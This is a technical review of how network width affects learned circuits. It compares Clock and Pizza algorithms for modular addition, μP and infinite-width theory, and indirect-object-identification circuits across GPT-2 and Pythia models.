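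Using several circles reduces the problem, since numbers opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When Zhong and colleagues restricted a Pizza model's embeddings to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got every sum wrong at certain distances between *a* and *b*. A Clock model's accuracy on a single circle did not depend on that distance.

A model can also add a circle with twice the frequency, on which opposite points of the original circle land in the same place. Yip and colleagues calculated that the extra circle contributes a term proportional to

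$$-\cos w(a-b)\,\cos w(a+b-c)$$

which helps the right answer most when *a* and *b* are opposite. This repair worked so well that the logits of their constant-attention model fitted the Clock formula better than the Pizza formula (R² of 0.98 against 0.86). The part of the logits that came from absolute values still fitted the Pizza formula almost perfectly, at 0.99. A model's logits alone can therefore suggest the wrong circuit.

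Zhong and colleagues found the same extra circles in their Pizza model, but the model hardly used them by the end of training. They suspected that weight decay had pruned the circles, which seems plausible because they set weight decay at 2, while Yip and colleagues set it at 0.01.

### Telling the circuits apart

To classify many models automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two measures. Gradient symmetricity compares how a logit responds to small changes in the two embeddings. With $Q_{abc}$ as the logit of answer *c* for inputs *a* and *b*, it is the average of

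$$\text{sim}\!\left(\frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_a},\ \frac{\partial Q_{abc}}{\partial E_b}\right)$$

over 100 random choices of *a*, *b* and *c*, where sim is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. The Pizza uses only the sum of the embeddings, so both gradients are the same and the measure is 1. In the Clock, the response to a change in $E_a$ depends on $E_b$, and the gradients generally differ.

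Distance irrelevance measures whether the logit of the right answer depends on the distance between the inputs. With $L_{ab}$ as that logit,

$$q = \frac{\text{average over } d \text{ of } \text{std}\,(L_{ab} : b - a = d)}{\text{std}\,(L_{ab} : \text{all } a, b)}$$

where *d* is taken modulo *p* and std is the standard deviation. A perfect Pizza scores 0, because all pairs at the same distance get the same logit. A perfect Clock would give every right answer the same logit, so the ratio would be 0/0. Real Clock models get a score only because their logits vary for other reasons.

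The two reference models differed clearly on both measures:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Constant | Learned |
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Circuit | Pizza | Clock |

(Zhong and colleagues swap the two circuits in one sentence of their paper, but their measurements and the rest of the text agree with the table.)

### Varying width and attention together

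To study the range between these two models, Zhong and colleagues introduced an attention rate α. After a head has computed its attention pattern *M*, they replace the pattern with

$$M' = \alpha M + (1-\alpha) J$$

where every entry of *J* is 1. At a rate of 0, each head simply adds the values of both tokens. At a rate of 1, attention works normally.

The researchers trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59, sampling the attention rate uniformly between 0 and 1 and the width between 32 and 512 on a logarithmic scale. Each model trained on 80% of the 3,481 possible pairs for 20,000 epochs. The researchers kept only runs that reached 100% accuracy on the remaining pairs.

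At a fixed width of 128, the models switched from Pizza to Clock as the attention rate increased. When width also varied, wider models switched at a higher attention rate. At some intermediate rates, a narrow model would tend to learn the Clock and a wide one the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues describe the boundary between the two algorithms as almost linear, but they drew it by logistic regression, which produces a straight line whatever the true shape.

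A lack of space in the residual stream is unlikely to explain this. Most of Yip and colleagues' constant-attention models used three to five frequencies, which take up six to ten dimensions, and even the narrowest stream in the experiment had 32. The result is therefore about which circuit training selects from those that fit.

The switch may also be less sharp inside a model than the classification suggests. Zhong and colleagues point out that some of a model's circles could work as Clocks and others as Pizzas, so a model near the boundary might contain both circuits.

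### Why wider models might favour the Pizza

Zhong and colleagues suggest that width strengthens the linear layers more than attention. A head gives each token a single attention weight at any width, while the linear layers produce longer vectors as the model widens. The Clock uses attention to compute its products, so it would need a higher attention rate to compete in a wider model.

They did not test this explanation directly, but they did test whether the trend continued by training transformers of width 1,024 with normal attention. "After several tries" they obtained a circular model with a gradient symmetricity of 0.995 and a distance irrelevance of 0.156, which meets their definition of a Pizza. This shows that a wide model can learn the Pizza even with normal attention. But they do not report how many of the other attempts produced Clocks, so the result is weak evidence for the trend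 and provides little information about its cause.

The design also makes the cause hard to identify, because other parts of the model grew with the residual stream:

| | Narrowest | Default | Widest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | 32 | 128 | 512 |
| Attention heads | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Head dimension | 8 | 32 | 128 |
| Neurons in the MLP layer | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |

The number of neurons is a plausible alternative cause, since the Pizza's angle doubling happens in the MLP layer. The fixed number of heads may matter too. Designers of language models usually add heads as they widen the stream, and extra heads would give a model more attention weights for computing products. If Zhong and colleagues' explanation is right, the shift towards the Pizza should be weaker in models that gain heads as they widen. Separating these factors would require varying the stream's width, the number of heads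 and the number of neurons one at a time.

Zhong and colleagues also kept the learning rate, weight decay and length of training the same at every width. A fixed learning rate and the scale of the initial weights can make wide and narrow models train differently, as the next section explains. The length of training could matter because a model with full attention showed a Pizza-like pattern early on, which the Clock gradually replaced. If wider models pass through this stage more slowly, some of them might be classified as Pizzas only because training stopped too soon. This explanation is a guess, since Zhong and colleagues published the sequence for only one model.

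### The models outside the comparison

Only 34.31% of the trained one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the main comparison excludes the rest. The excluded models also added correctly, but their embeddings formed lines or more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left most of these models unexplained. Among models with two to four layers, 6% to 12% had circular embeddings.

Zhong and colleagues set a strict threshold. They required the four directions in which the embeddings varied most to match pure waves with an average score of at least 99.5%. A model whose main directions each mixed two frequencies would fail this test even if it used circles, so some of the excluded models may have used a Clock or a Pizza.

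Because the plot excludes non-circular models, its boundary separates Clock from Pizza only among circular models and doesn't show the most likely outcome of training at each width. Zhong and colleagues noticed non-circular models at low attention rates, so the excluded runs may not be spread evenly across the plot. The pattern became noisier when they included the non-circular models.

However, the boundary does not seem to depend on small details of the setup. Zhong and colleagues obtained very similar results with a smoother activation function, with separate embeddings for the two inputs, and with an equals sign added to the input.

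### One abstract algorithm

Two 2025 papers with overlapping authors challenged the distinction between Clock and Pizza. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that both follow an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a group of evenly spaced numbers, and only one number below 91 belongs to both groups.

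A prime modulus such as 59 can't be split into factors in this way. But a neuron tuned to one frequency still responds to a group of numbers, namely those that lie close together on its circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. If the right answer is 0, the three frequencies in Model A would give these groups:

| Frequency | Numbers nearest to 0 on the circle |
|---|---|
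| 17 | 45, 52, **0**, 7, 14 |
| 3 | 19, 39, **0**, 20, 40 |
| 44 | 51, 55, **0**, 4, 8 |

Only 0 appears in all three. A network can therefore find the answer by combining a few frequencies, none of which identifies it clearly.

McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needs to grow only with the logarithm of the modulus. By their formula, four random frequencies are enough for a modulus of 59 to give at least an even chance that the right answer's logit beats every other by 10% of the maximum possible logit. A modulus of 5,900 would need eight. In their experiments, the number of learned frequencies grew roughly logarithmically in networks with constant attention, learned attention and no attention.

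This argument still allows for an effect of width. McCracken and colleagues compare their algorithm to a general search procedure that programmers can implement in different ways. They accept that Clock and Pizza circuits can compute the same features very differently, so the two are still different circuits even if they share a strategy. If they are right, width may affect how a model combines the two inputs on each circle, but not the overall strategy of combining several circles.

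They also found that layer size affects how cleanly neurons separate frequencies. In networks with fewer neurons per layer, some neurons carried a weaker second frequency alongside their main one. Adding neurons made this rarer, so a single wave described each neuron better. This result is about the width of the MLP layer, not the residual stream.

### One shared geometry

*On the Geometry and Topology of Representations* makes a stronger claim. In it, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that models with constant and learned attention use the same circuit, and that the Clock as Zhong and colleagues describe it does not occur naturally. They start from the finding that the input to a neuron in the first MLP layer is approximately

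$$\cos(wa + \varphi_L) + \cos(wb + \varphi_R)$$

where each φ shifts one of the waves. If the two shifts are equal in every neuron, all neurons of that frequency depend only on the sum of the two embeddings. The inputs for all pairs then form a flat disc, as in the Pizza. If the shifts are independent, the neurons keep *a* and *b* separate, and the inputs form a torus (the surface of a ring) in four dimensions. Neither case gives the Clock, in which attention has already added the angles and the points lie on a circle.

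Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained 703 models of each of four types and compared the shifts in their neurons, using a statistic that is 0 when two distributions are identical. Models with constant attention differed from models with learned attention by only 0.03. Both differed by 0.17 to 0.20 from networks that receive the two embeddings side by side, which formed a torus. They also examined the Clock model that Zhong and colleagues had published. For the frequency they plotted, its neurons' inputs formed a disc too, with two dimensions explaining more than 99% of the variance. Its neurons were most active when *a* and *b* were close, which was supposed to be a sign of the Pizza.

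This is good evidence that attention does not complete the addition before the MLP layer. The evidence that the two types of model are the same is weaker. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recalculated both of Zhong and colleagues' measures and found that the two types overlapped. But the statistic comparing the two types on gradient symmetricity was 0.78, which they label a very strong difference in their table. They also report that some neurons in models with learned attention respond directly to *a* + *b*, which requires a product of the inputs. They describe attention as a weak source of non-linearity. Models with learned attention may therefore mostly use the Pizza algorithm, with some Clock-like computation added.

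The two sets of results can both be correct, because they measure different things. The disc describes a model's activity on its 59 learned embeddings. Gradients describe how the output would change if those embeddings moved slightly, including the effect of any change in the attention pattern. Two models could have similar activity and still respond differently to small changes in their embeddings.

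Some researchers still treat the algorithms as distinct. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), a paper on modular multiplication, cites the Pizza as an alternative to the Clock and separately mentions the proposal to unify them.

If Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are right, the boundary that Zhong and colleagues found does not separate two circuits. Gradient symmetricity and distance irrelevance did change with width, though, and that still needs an explanation. Wider models might make less use of the products that attention can compute, while the rest of the circuit stays the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues kept the embedding width at 128, so their results do not show whether the geometry changes with width.

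An ablation could help decide between these accounts. Researchers could replace each head's attention pattern with its average over all inputs, using trained models of several widths from both sides of the boundary. A model that uses the Pizza algorithm should keep almost all of its accuracy, whereas one that relies on attention to multiply its inputs should fail. The drop in accuracy would also show how much a model depends on those products, even if no sharp line separates the two algorithms.

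## Widening a network while matching its training

The shift between Clock and Pizza could come from how the wider models trained rather than from their extra dimensions, because the usual choice of starting weights and learning rate makes small and large layers learn differently. Theorists have worked out a correction, mostly for networks whose hidden layers all grow together, which is what they mean by increasing "width".

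### One training step

A network with a single hidden layer is enough to show the problem. It takes one number ξ, passes it to *n* neurons and adds up their activations:

$$h_i = u_i\,\xi, \qquad x_i = \varphi(h_i), \qquad f = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i\, x_i$$

where φ is the activation function. Suppose that ξ, the input weights $u_i$ and the activations $x_i$ all have a typical size of about 1. The output weights $v_i$ start as random numbers of typical size *s*. The usual choice is $s = 1/\sqrt{n}$, because *n* random terms partly cancel and their sum grows only as $\sqrt{n}$. The output *f* then starts at about 1 for any *n*.

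Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the output. With learning rate η, and leaving out the derivative of the loss (also about 1), the changes are

$$\Delta v_i \sim \eta\, x_i, \qquad \Delta u_i \sim \eta\, v_i\, \varphi'(h_i)\,\xi$$

Unlike the random starting weights, the changes to the output weights all push *f* in the same direction, so they add up to a change of about η*n*. At a learning rate of 0.01, *f* changes by about 1 with 100 neurons and by about 100 with 10,000, so a learning rate that suits the small layer is far too high for the large one.

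We can correct this by giving each layer a learning rate at which its changes shift the output by about 1. For the output weights, that rate is 1/*n*. For the input weights, suppose that each activation changes by δ. Each neuron then shifts the output by *s*δ, and all of them together shift it by *ns*δ. Setting this to 1 gives

$$\delta = \frac{1}{n s}$$

With the usual starting weights, δ is $1/\sqrt{n}$, so each activation moves less as the layer grows. If the output weights start at 1/*n* instead, δ is 1 for a layer of any size. The typical sizes, ignoring constants, are:

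| | Usual start, 100 neurons | Usual start, 10,000 neurons | Small start, 100 neurons | Small start, 10,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output weight before the step | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Change in an output weight | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| Change in an input weight or activation | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Output before the step | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Change in the output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

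All four networks change their output by the same amount, but only those with a small initialization change what their neurons respond to by an amount that doesn't depend on the number of neurons.

### Two infinite-width limits

Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, asked what happens to deeper networks as *n* goes to infinity. With the usual start, the activations stop moving altogether, yet the output still learns, because infinitely many tiny changes add up. A fixed function *K*, the neural tangent kernel, then describes the whole of training. After a step on input $\xi_t$, the output for any other input ξ becomes

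$$f_{t+1}(\xi) = f_t(\xi) - \eta\, K(\xi, \xi_t)\, \mathcal{L}'$$

where $\mathcal{L}'$ is the derivative of the loss at $\xi_t$. *K* measures how much learning about one input affects the output for another, and the architecture and the distribution of starting weights determine it before training begins.

Training in this kernel limit can't build a circuit, because the network can only reweight the random features it starts with. An induction head, for example, could not form, because its attention pattern would barely change from its random initialization. Yang and Hu illustrated this limitation with Word2Vec, an early method for learning word vectors. In the kernel limit, the vectors for US cities and states remained essentially random. In networks that learned features, the vectors for cities separated from those for states, and the separation became clearer as the networks widened.

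The small start leads to the other limit, in which activations keep changing and the network learns features even at infinite width. Yang and Hu prove that, within a broad family of scaling rules for feed-forward networks, every rule that trains without blowing up gives either a kernel limit or a feature-learning limit, but not both. The proof keeps the number of training steps fixed as the width grows.

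Their maximal update parametrisation, or μP, extends the small start to networks of any depth. Compared with the usual set-up, it divides the output by $\sqrt{n}$, multiplies the first layer's gradient by *n* and keeps the learning rate constant as *n* grows. It is the only stable rule in the family that lets every weight matrix change as much as possible without making the activations or the output grow with *n*. With the Adam training algorithm, the main practical change is to divide the hidden layers' learning rate by *m* when the layers are made *m* times as wide. Engineers like μP because they can tune the learning rate on a small model and reuse it for a large one.

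The kernel limit describes most real networks poorly, even those with the usual set-up. In *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling*, Haas, Bordt and colleagues (2025) found that networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, tolerate higher learning rates than the theory allows and keep learning features in every hidden layer. Networks trained with squared error don't, and Yang and Hu had used squared error to check their predicted maximum learning rates. So a wide language model with standard settings can still form circuits, but its features won't necessarily change at the same rate as those of a narrow one.

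### Vyas and colleagues' comparison

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023), in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*, used μP to train networks that differed only in width. They studied image classifiers and transformers, mostly without repeating training data, and treated the widest network of each kind as a stand-in for the infinite limit. The size at which the loss curves came close to agreeing depended on the task:

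| Task | Network | Size needed for close agreement | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m (small images) | ResNet-18 | 128 channels | One pass through 5 million images |
| ImageNet (photographs) | ResNet-18 | About 512 channels | Four passes, with altered copies of the images |
| Wikitext-103 (filling in hidden words) | 4-layer transformer | Residual stream of about 4,000 | One pass |

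The agreement extended beyond average loss. As width grew, the logit of the right answer on individual test images and hidden words approached the widest network's value. The transformers' attention patterns and the networks' feature kernels, which record how similar the activations are for each pair of inputs, also approached those of the widest network. When Vyas and colleagues trained the same transformers with standard scaling, the widest failed to learn because the learning rate was too high, and the predictions of the others didn't approach a common value in any regular order. Someone who saw only those runs might have concluded that width changes what a transformer learns.

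Narrow networks diverged from wide ones later in training, and sooner on harder tasks. Part of the gap came from random starting weights, which affect narrow networks more, and averaging the outputs of several networks removes this part. But even an average of many narrow networks did worse than a single wide one. Vyas and colleagues call the remaining gap the bias of narrower width. In a simplified case, they traced it to the kernel of narrow networks, under which more of the task lies in directions that train slowly. Networks of different widths agreed even less when they trained on repeated data. When half the labels in a small image dataset were wrong, some averages of narrower networks beat averages of wider ones.

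These results make it plausible that sufficiently wide transformers learn the same circuits, at least early in training. Vyas and colleagues suggest that infinite-width theory might explain induction heads, but they didn't look for any. Matching attention patterns would not show that the circuits were the same, since an induction head's pattern, for example, would look the same whether its circuit used key composition or query composition. Vyas and colleagues kept the number of heads fixed, so the head dimension grew with the residual stream, as it did in the Clock and Pizza experiment.

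In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) describe a belief behind much of this research, the Discretization Hypothesis. It holds that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation of an infinite one, much as a grid of points approximates a smooth surface. If so, widening a network while matching its training mostly brings it closer to that infinite network, and a circuit found only in narrow models would be an artifact of the approximation. They present the hypothesis as unproven and say that a benefit obtainable only from finite size would refute it.

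### How long the matching lasts

μP controls training exactly only in theory. Kosson, Welborn and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Decay may matter more than μP for Learning Rate Transfer*, tested its assumptions on Llama-style language models. For a layer with weights *W* and output *Y*, they split the relative change in the output into two factors:

$$\frac{\lVert \Delta Y \rVert}{\lVert Y \rVert} = \frac{\alpha_{\Delta W}}{\alpha_W} \cdot \frac{\lVert \Delta W \rVert}{\lVert W \rVert}$$

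The α terms measure how well the update and the existing weights line up with the layer's inputs. μP makes relative weight changes smaller in wider models, on the assumption that the ratio of these terms grows with the square root of the width. In practice, the ratio soon fell to about 1 at every width. From then on, weights should change by the same fraction in narrow and wide models, but μP with standard weight decay makes that fraction four times smaller in a model 16 times as wide.

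The assumption fails partly because of batch size. μP's theory treats the width as much larger than the number of tokens in a batch, but these models had at most 6,144 inputs per layer and processed about a million tokens per batch. Increasing weight decay by the same factor by which μP lowers the learning rate restored the match for the rest of training. Kosson and colleagues conclude that μP itself mainly makes the start of training gentler.

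Researchers comparing circuits at different widths would have to measure how fast the features change throughout training, not just apply μP at the start. Some of the late divergence that Vyas and colleagues saw may have come from imperfect matching rather than narrow width.

### Tests on transformers and their heads

Recent matched experiments on transformers often widen the model by adding heads of a fixed size. *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling* (2026) scaled GPT-2-style models up to a width of 4,096 with a head dimension of 64, and found that features kept a stable size and tuned settings carried over. *Spectral Reach* (2026) repeated an image experiment under μP at widths from 96 to 384 to separate the effect of width from that of the intensity of feature learning. These experiments come close to what a study of circuits would need, but no study appears to have trained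 transformers at several widths with matched scaling and then compared their circuits by ablation.

Adding heads may itself affect what a model learns. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) trained small transformers on tasks that require attending to a few specific positions. Adding heads consistently lowered the final loss, whether the head dimension was 4, 8 or 16. To explain this, the paper proposes that each head has an independent chance of learning the right pattern. If that chance were 10%, for illustration, at least one head would succeed in 57% of models with 8 heads and in 97% of those with 32. A wider model would then form the circuit more reliably, even if a narrower one were wide enough to contain it.

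Direct counts of circuit components come from models that differ in much more than width. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) found induction circuits of between 3 and 11 heads in models from 124 million to about a billion parameters. The count was 11 in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and 3 in the 1-billion-parameter one, which is twice as wide. But the wider model also has a third fewer layers and a third as many heads, and the smaller model's count came from a screen of all its heads, so the difference is weak evidence of how width affects circuit size.

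Any such comparison also needs several models at each width. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) asks whether two teams that train the same architecture on the same data would get the same attention heads, and warns against treating a circuit from one training run as representative. A difference between one narrow and one wide model could easily come from their random starting weights, as differences between some of Gibson and colleagues' models did.

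### A compact solution in a wide stream

Models don't necessarily use all their width. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on sequences produced by five hidden processes running side by side. Each token was a single number that combined one symbol from each process, and nothing indicated that the processes were separate.

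To predict the next token, a model must track what the text so far implies about the processes. Two numbers are enough for each process, so a factored representation, which tracks the processes separately, needs 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. A joint representation, which tracks every combination of their states, needs 3⁵ − 1 = 242. Both give equally good predictions if the processes are independent.

At the start of training, it took about 100 dimensions to cover 95% of the variation in the residual stream. The number dropped below 10 and then settled at 11, with the processes in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A joint representation would have needed 135 dimensions to cover the same share, more than the main models could hold with their width of 120. Models of width 480 provide stronger evidence because they had plenty of room for the joint representation and still gave similar results.

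Shai and colleagues then replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the processes, because a token now carries information about all of them or about none, and a factored representation loses some of that information. The models still collapsed to about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. With 20% noise they stayed near 10, and with more noise they gradually used more dimensions, which improved their predictions.

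Shai and colleagues interpret this as a built-in preference for factoring. Another possible reason is that the models learn the largest components of the task first and add smaller ones later, a tendency Simon and colleagues describe in many simplified networks. Under either explanation, a comparison of two widths could depend on when in training it is made, since a wide model may start with the same compact solution as a narrow one and use its extra width only later. Shai and colleagues measured the geometry of the activations but did not trace which heads or neurons produced it. The larger models also had four times as many neurons per MLP layer, so the comparison did not isolate the effect of widening the residual stream.

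### Widening the stream but not the layers

*Virtual Width Networks* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed research team, comes closer to isolating it. In a standard transformer, the layers widen with the residual stream, so the cost of computation grows with the square of the width. The ByteDance design (unrelated to virtual weights) widens the token embeddings and the stream but leaves the attention and MLP layers at their original width *D*. At each layer:

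1. A small matrix mixes the wide stream down to *D* dimensions.
2. The attention or MLP layer processes this vector as usual.
3. Another small matrix spreads the result over the wide stream and adds it to a remixed copy of what was there before.

For example, expanding a 4,096-dimensional stream eightfold gives each token 32,768 dimensions of storage, but each layer still reads only 4,096 at a time. A final matrix reduces the stream to *D* dimensions again before the unembedding, so the extra storage does not change the rank limit on the model's next-token scores.

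The researchers tested an eightfold expansion in a language model that uses 3.3 billion parameters for each token. The expanded model matched the original's next-token loss with 2.5 times fewer training tokens, and its loss for predicting two tokens ahead with 3.5 times fewer. The advantage grew during training, and average accuracy on a set of benchmarks also improved. Across several expansion factors, the loss fell roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the factor.

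The gain came without widening the layers, which fits Elhage and colleagues' expectation that the stream's dimensions are in high demand. But the small matrices also give each layer new ways to combine earlier outputs, and they depend partly on the text, so the stream is no longer a plain sum. Some of the gain may come from this flexibility rather than from storage. The reported measurements were of loss, training efficiency and benchmark accuracy, not circuits, so it is unknown whether the wider stream led to different circuits or let the same ones work with less interference.

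## Indirect object identification in models of different sizes

Directly comparing the circuits of wider and narrower language models requires a task that models of many sizes can do and whose circuit researchers have already worked out in at least one of them. Indirect object identification meets both conditions.

### The circuit in GPT-2 small

A model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object, not "John", the subject. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. GPT-2 small gave the indirect object a higher logit than the subject in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences, and the average difference was 3.56. One simple way to solve the task is to find all the names, discard any that occurs twice and output the remaining one. The 26 attention heads in the circuit do roughly this,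 and they are easiest to follow by working backwards from the prediction.

In the last step, three name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) copy "Mary" to the output. At the final "to", they give "Mary" 59% of their attention on average. To check that these heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed many names through each head's OV circuit. The input name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

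Four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 reduce the name movers' attention to "John". They attend from the final "to" to the second "John", and their output enters the name movers' queries. The output contains both the name and the position where it first occurred, and the position reduces attention more than the name does.

Duplicate-token heads and induction heads supply this position. At the second "John", two duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. Two induction heads, fed by previous-token heads, get the same information by attending to the token after the first "John". An induction head would normally predict that token, but here its output indicates the position of the first "John". Wang and colleagues replaced the output of both types of head with output from sentences where the position differed. This reduced the logit difference by at least 88%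 as much as doing the same to the S-inhibition heads. Changing the names but not the position had less than 8% of that effect.

Two negative name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10 (layer, then head), attend to names just as the name movers do but lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues speculate that this limits the loss when the model gets the name wrong.

Ablating all three name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads, called backup name movers, took over their function. These heads took on this role only under ablation, and the circuit includes the eight strongest. Ablation can therefore change the circuit it is supposed to reveal, which complicates using it to compare circuits.

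On their own, the 26 heads keep 87% of the full model's logit difference. They did worse on a stricter test, which searched for groups of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the full model differently. In the worst case, the gap between the two was also 87% of the original logit difference, so the model has ways of doing the task that the circuit leaves out. Still, the account correctly predicted that a second mention of "Mary" would cause more errors if the model relies on detecting duplicates. Adding "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23%, while an extra mention of "John" lowered it to 0.4%.

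Wang and colleagues also looked briefly at the next larger model, GPT-2 medium. A small set of heads again had most of the direct effect on the logits, but not all of them attended to the two names.

### From patching to attribution

Most searches for circuits start from activation patching. Researchers run the model on a normal sentence and on a corrupted one, such as the same sentence with a different name replacing the second "John". They then repeat the normal run with one component's output replaced by its output from the corrupted run, and measure how much the logit difference changes. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, replaces the output only along chosen paths, for example from one head to the queries of the name movers. This let them work backwards from the logits to the name movers, then to the S-inhibition heads, and so on.

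Testing every edge in this way takes one run per edge, and GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges between its heads and MLP layers. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from gradients. For an edge from component *u* to component *v*, the score is

$$(z_u' - z_u)^\top\, \nabla_v L(s)$$

where $z_u$ is the output of *u* on the normal sentence *s*, $z_u'$ is its output on the corrupted one, and $\nabla_v L$ measures how the loss responds to small changes in the input of *v*. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the scores of all edges.

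The estimate extends a straight line from the normal run, so it fails where the loss is flat. Suppose an edge carries 3 in the normal run and 0 in the corrupted one, and the loss is max(0, 2 − *z*) when the edge carries *z*. Corrupting the edge raises the loss from 0 to 2, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so the edge gets a score of 0.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, proposed a remedy. Their method, edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), averages the gradient over several blends of the two sentences:

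$$(z_u' - z_u)^\top\, \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \nabla_v L\!\left(s' + \tfrac{k}{m}(s - s')\right)$$

Here *s* and *s′* are the token embeddings of the normal and corrupted sentences, and the researchers used *m* = 5. If the edge in the example changes in proportion to the blend, it takes the values 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is −1 at the first three values and 0 at the last two, so the average gradient is −0.6 and the score is 1.8, close to the true effect of 2.

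A greedy search then picks edges with high scores and discards any that are not on a path from the input to the output. Finally, the researchers corrupt all the other edges and measure faithfulness. In GPT-2 small, EAP-IG found more faithful circuits than the simpler method on many of the six tasks. Yet circuits from both methods shared most of their nodes with reference circuits that other researchers had found by direct intervention. Two circuits can therefore have very similar nodes even when only one of them does the task.

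### The same steps in larger models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues applied EAP-IG to Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, at many points in training. For each model, they looked for the smallest circuit that reached at least 80% of the model's performance, starting with a single edge and allowing up to 5% of all edges. They did this for four tasks: indirect object identification, subject-verb agreement, the greater-than task and choosing "he" or "she" to match a name.

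A list of edges does not show what a circuit computes, so for indirect objects they also used path patching. They classified heads by their behaviour and measured how much of the effect at each step came from the expected types:

1. How much of the direct effect on the logits comes from name movers and copy-suppression heads, which lower the logits of repeated words?
2. How much of the effect on the name movers comes from S-inhibition heads?
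3. How much of the effect on the S-inhibition heads comes from induction and duplicate-token heads?

Pythia-70M never learned the task. In the models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the scores were generally above 50%, and the score for the first step was above 70%. All of these models used name-mover, copy-suppression and S-inhibition heads. The main difference was in Pythia-160M, whose circuit had no duplicate-token heads and relied on induction heads to find the repeated name.

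When a step scores just above 50%, heads of unknown function account for almost half of it. The criterion for the third step was also fairly loose, since any head with an above-average induction or duplicate-token score could qualify. There is good evidence that these models share the main steps, but two of them could still differ considerably in the rest.

Different components can implement the same algorithm. In Pythia-160M, for example, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion training tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, the model kept its ability, and the path-patching scores stayed level, so the algorithm apparently had not changed. There is no natural way to match individual heads between two models, so "the same circuit" can only mean that heads of the same types pass the same information in the same order.

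The same type of head can have different effects in different models. In GPT-2 small, copy-suppression heads lower the logit of the correct name and hurt performance. In Pythia, they mostly lower the logit of the wrong name, because it occurs more often, and so improve performance.

### What the Pythia models can show about width

Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, trained every model in the family on the same data in the same order, with the same batch size. This removes two common causes of differences between models. The models' dimensions are as follows, with the last two columns worked out from the others:

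| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Width | Learning rate (× 10⁻⁴) | Head dimension | Heads and MLP layers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 512 | 10.0 | 64 | 54 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 768 | 6.0 | 64 | 156 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 1,024 | 3.0 | 64 | 408 |
| 1.0B | 16 | 8 | 2,048 | 3.0 | 256 | 144 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 2,048 | 2.0 | 128 | 408 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 2,560 | 1.6 | 80 | 1,056 |
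| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 4,096 | 1.2 | 128 | 1,056 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 5,120 | 1.2 | 128 | 1,476 |

The study by Tigges and colleagues comes closest to testing width with its 410-million and 1.4-billion-parameter models, which have the same depth. Both models learned the task, and both used the main head types. So doubling the width, along with the head dimension and the size of the MLP layers, did not produce a different algorithm. However, Tigges and colleagues did not analyse this pair separately, and published circuit sizes only as curves for each model and one correlation per task. The two models' training is also not properly matched, because under μP doubling the width would halve the learning rate of the hidden layers, but Pythia's falls by only a third.

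The 2.8-billion and 6.9-billion models are a second pair with the same depth and number of heads. Tigges and colleagues did not search for circuits in the larger one because of the resources required, but they tracked its performance. Models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned the task fastest, while the 6.9-billion and 12-billion models learned it about as fast as Pythia-160M. The wider model of this pair therefore learned more slowly, possibly because of its lower learning rate.

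Circuit size did grow with model size. Tigges and colleagues averaged the number of nodes in each model's circuits over training and correlated this with the number of parameters:

| Task | Correlation of circuit size with model size |
|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.72 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.72 |
| Greater-than | 0.90 |
| Gendered pronouns | 0.60 |

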